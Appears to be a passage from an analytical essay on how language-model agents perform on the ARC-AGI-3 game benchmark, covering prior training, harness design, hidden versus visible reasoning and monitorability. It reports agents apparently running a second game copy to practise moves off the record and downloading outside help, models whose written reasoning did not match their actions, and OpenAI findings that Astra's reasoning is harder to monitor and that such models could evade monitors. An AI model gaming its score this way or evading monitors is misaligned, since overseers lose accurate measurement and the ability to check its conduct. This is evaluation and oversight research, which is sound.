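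Switching off reasoning also greatly reduced performance in Botos and colleagues' experiment. The models then solved only 13% to 31% of levels, with DeepSeek V3.2 falling from 65% to 18%. They could use little of whatever they had learned about games in general without working through the particular game in writing.

People can still build too much of their own understanding into such a setup. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that a team at Duke University developed on three of the public games. The setup raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but left it at 0% on another. The team's ideas about how to play evidently suited some games and not others.

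Scores rose when either the weights or the setup improved and the other stayed the same. Training therefore seems to have given the models the ability to build structure, which they still had to do in each new game. This counts against the view that programmers have to supply the concepts. It does not vindicate Silver and Sutton's plan to rely less on human data, because these models started from human writing, which contains centuries of people's ideas about objects, causes and goals.

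### Counting the earlier training

A few dozen actions per level is a tiny amount of experience only if earlier training is not counted. Suppose a model had already been trained on 10 trillion tokens. Divided among the 55 semi-private games, that would be about 180 billion tokens per game. Divided among a billion different tasks that the same model goes on to perform, it would be 10,000 tokens per task. Tokens and environment steps are different units, but the example shows how much the amount of earlier training counted toward each task depends on the number of tasks.

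The other agents in Botos and colleagues' study also had information about the games. EMPA had the language in which people had written them, and the neural agents trained directly on the levels. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the general knowledge that reasoning models gain in training. The models can draw on some of this knowledge even when objects are disguised. When DeepSeek V3.2 died after touching an object labelled only by its colour, gold, it wrote that gold might be expected to be treasure.

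Earlier training may also have included very similar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles are grids of numbers that each stand for a colour. Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them, so it had probably seen such puzzles before. The benchmark's designers think a developer could generate millions of imitation puzzles and train a model on them. Keeping ARC-AGI-3's test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but it could still train on imitations.

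Agents with broad access to a computer can also gain experience that nobody counts. In an early version of Rodionov's tests, one agent appears to have started a second copy of a game, where it could try out moves without affecting its score. Another apparently downloaded material from the internet about a game. Rodionov blocked both methods and discarded the affected results.

The scores are therefore strong evidence that a trained model can adapt to a new game from very little play, but they do not show that its network learns more from each piece of experience than Double DQN's does.

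### Visible notes and hidden reasoning

Astra seems to score lower when people can read what it carries from one turn to the next. Its two best scores were 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only what it writes in its visible reply, so a person can read everything it passes between turns, apart from what is in its weights. OpenAI's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot see.

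| Reasoning effort | Visible notes only | Hidden reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's notes may leave out much of what it knows about a game, since a note about three mechanisms does not record why the model thinks they matter or which alternatives it has rejected. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work these things out again.

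However, the two setups also differ in how they handle long conversations. According to The Decoder's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's setup summarises old parts of the conversation when it becomes too long, while the standard setup cuts them off. If an early discovery about a key is cut off, the model may need more actions to make it again. A summary could preserve that discovery whether or not the model's reasoning was hidden.

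In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort was set to "none", so there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet OpenAI's setup still raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that 96.7% is 34 points above the standard setup's score at maximum effort. Better handling of the conversation could therefore account for much of the gap.

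Oddly, Astra also did better in the standard setup with no reasoning effort than with low effort. Perhaps, without hidden reasoning, it wrote more of its working in the visible reply and so had more to read on the next turn. Comparing the length and content of the replies at the two settings would test this. A fair estimate of how much readability reduces performance would need two setups that summarise old material in the same way and differ only in whether they keep the hidden reasoning.

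### Whether written reasoning reflects what drives the model

Even if people could read all of a model's reasoning, it might not accurately explain why the model acted. Solve rates fell when Botos and colleagues switched reasoning off, which shows that the reasoning helps, but not that every statement in it is true or even that the model does what it writes. For example, some of the smaller models described a shorter route and then repeated the longer one.

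Written reasoning can still help researchers find faults. Opus 4.7's reasoning showed that it had won a level with a wrong theory about clicking, which researchers could not have learned from the score alone. Its later clicks fitted the same theory, so the text helped explain its behaviour in this case. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so the researchers reran it in a mode that prompted it for more explicit descriptions. Those descriptions may not match what it would have written otherwise.

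A more direct test would be to change a note and see whether the model's next actions change to match, similar to the interventions on the Sokoban agent's activations. For example, if Astra's note gave the wrong length for a mechanism, a model that relied on the note would adjust the mechanism by the wrong amount. If the model adjusted it correctly anyway, it must have got the length from somewhere else, such as the current image.

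The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's own evaluations, which found a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's written reasoning can be monitored compared with earlier models. A monitor here is a system that reads the reasoning to detect unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to do so.

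OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a monitor has nothing to read when a model can do a task without writing anything down. Astra scored 96.7% without reasoning effort, which suggests that learning a small new game may now be one of those tasks, given good enough memory.
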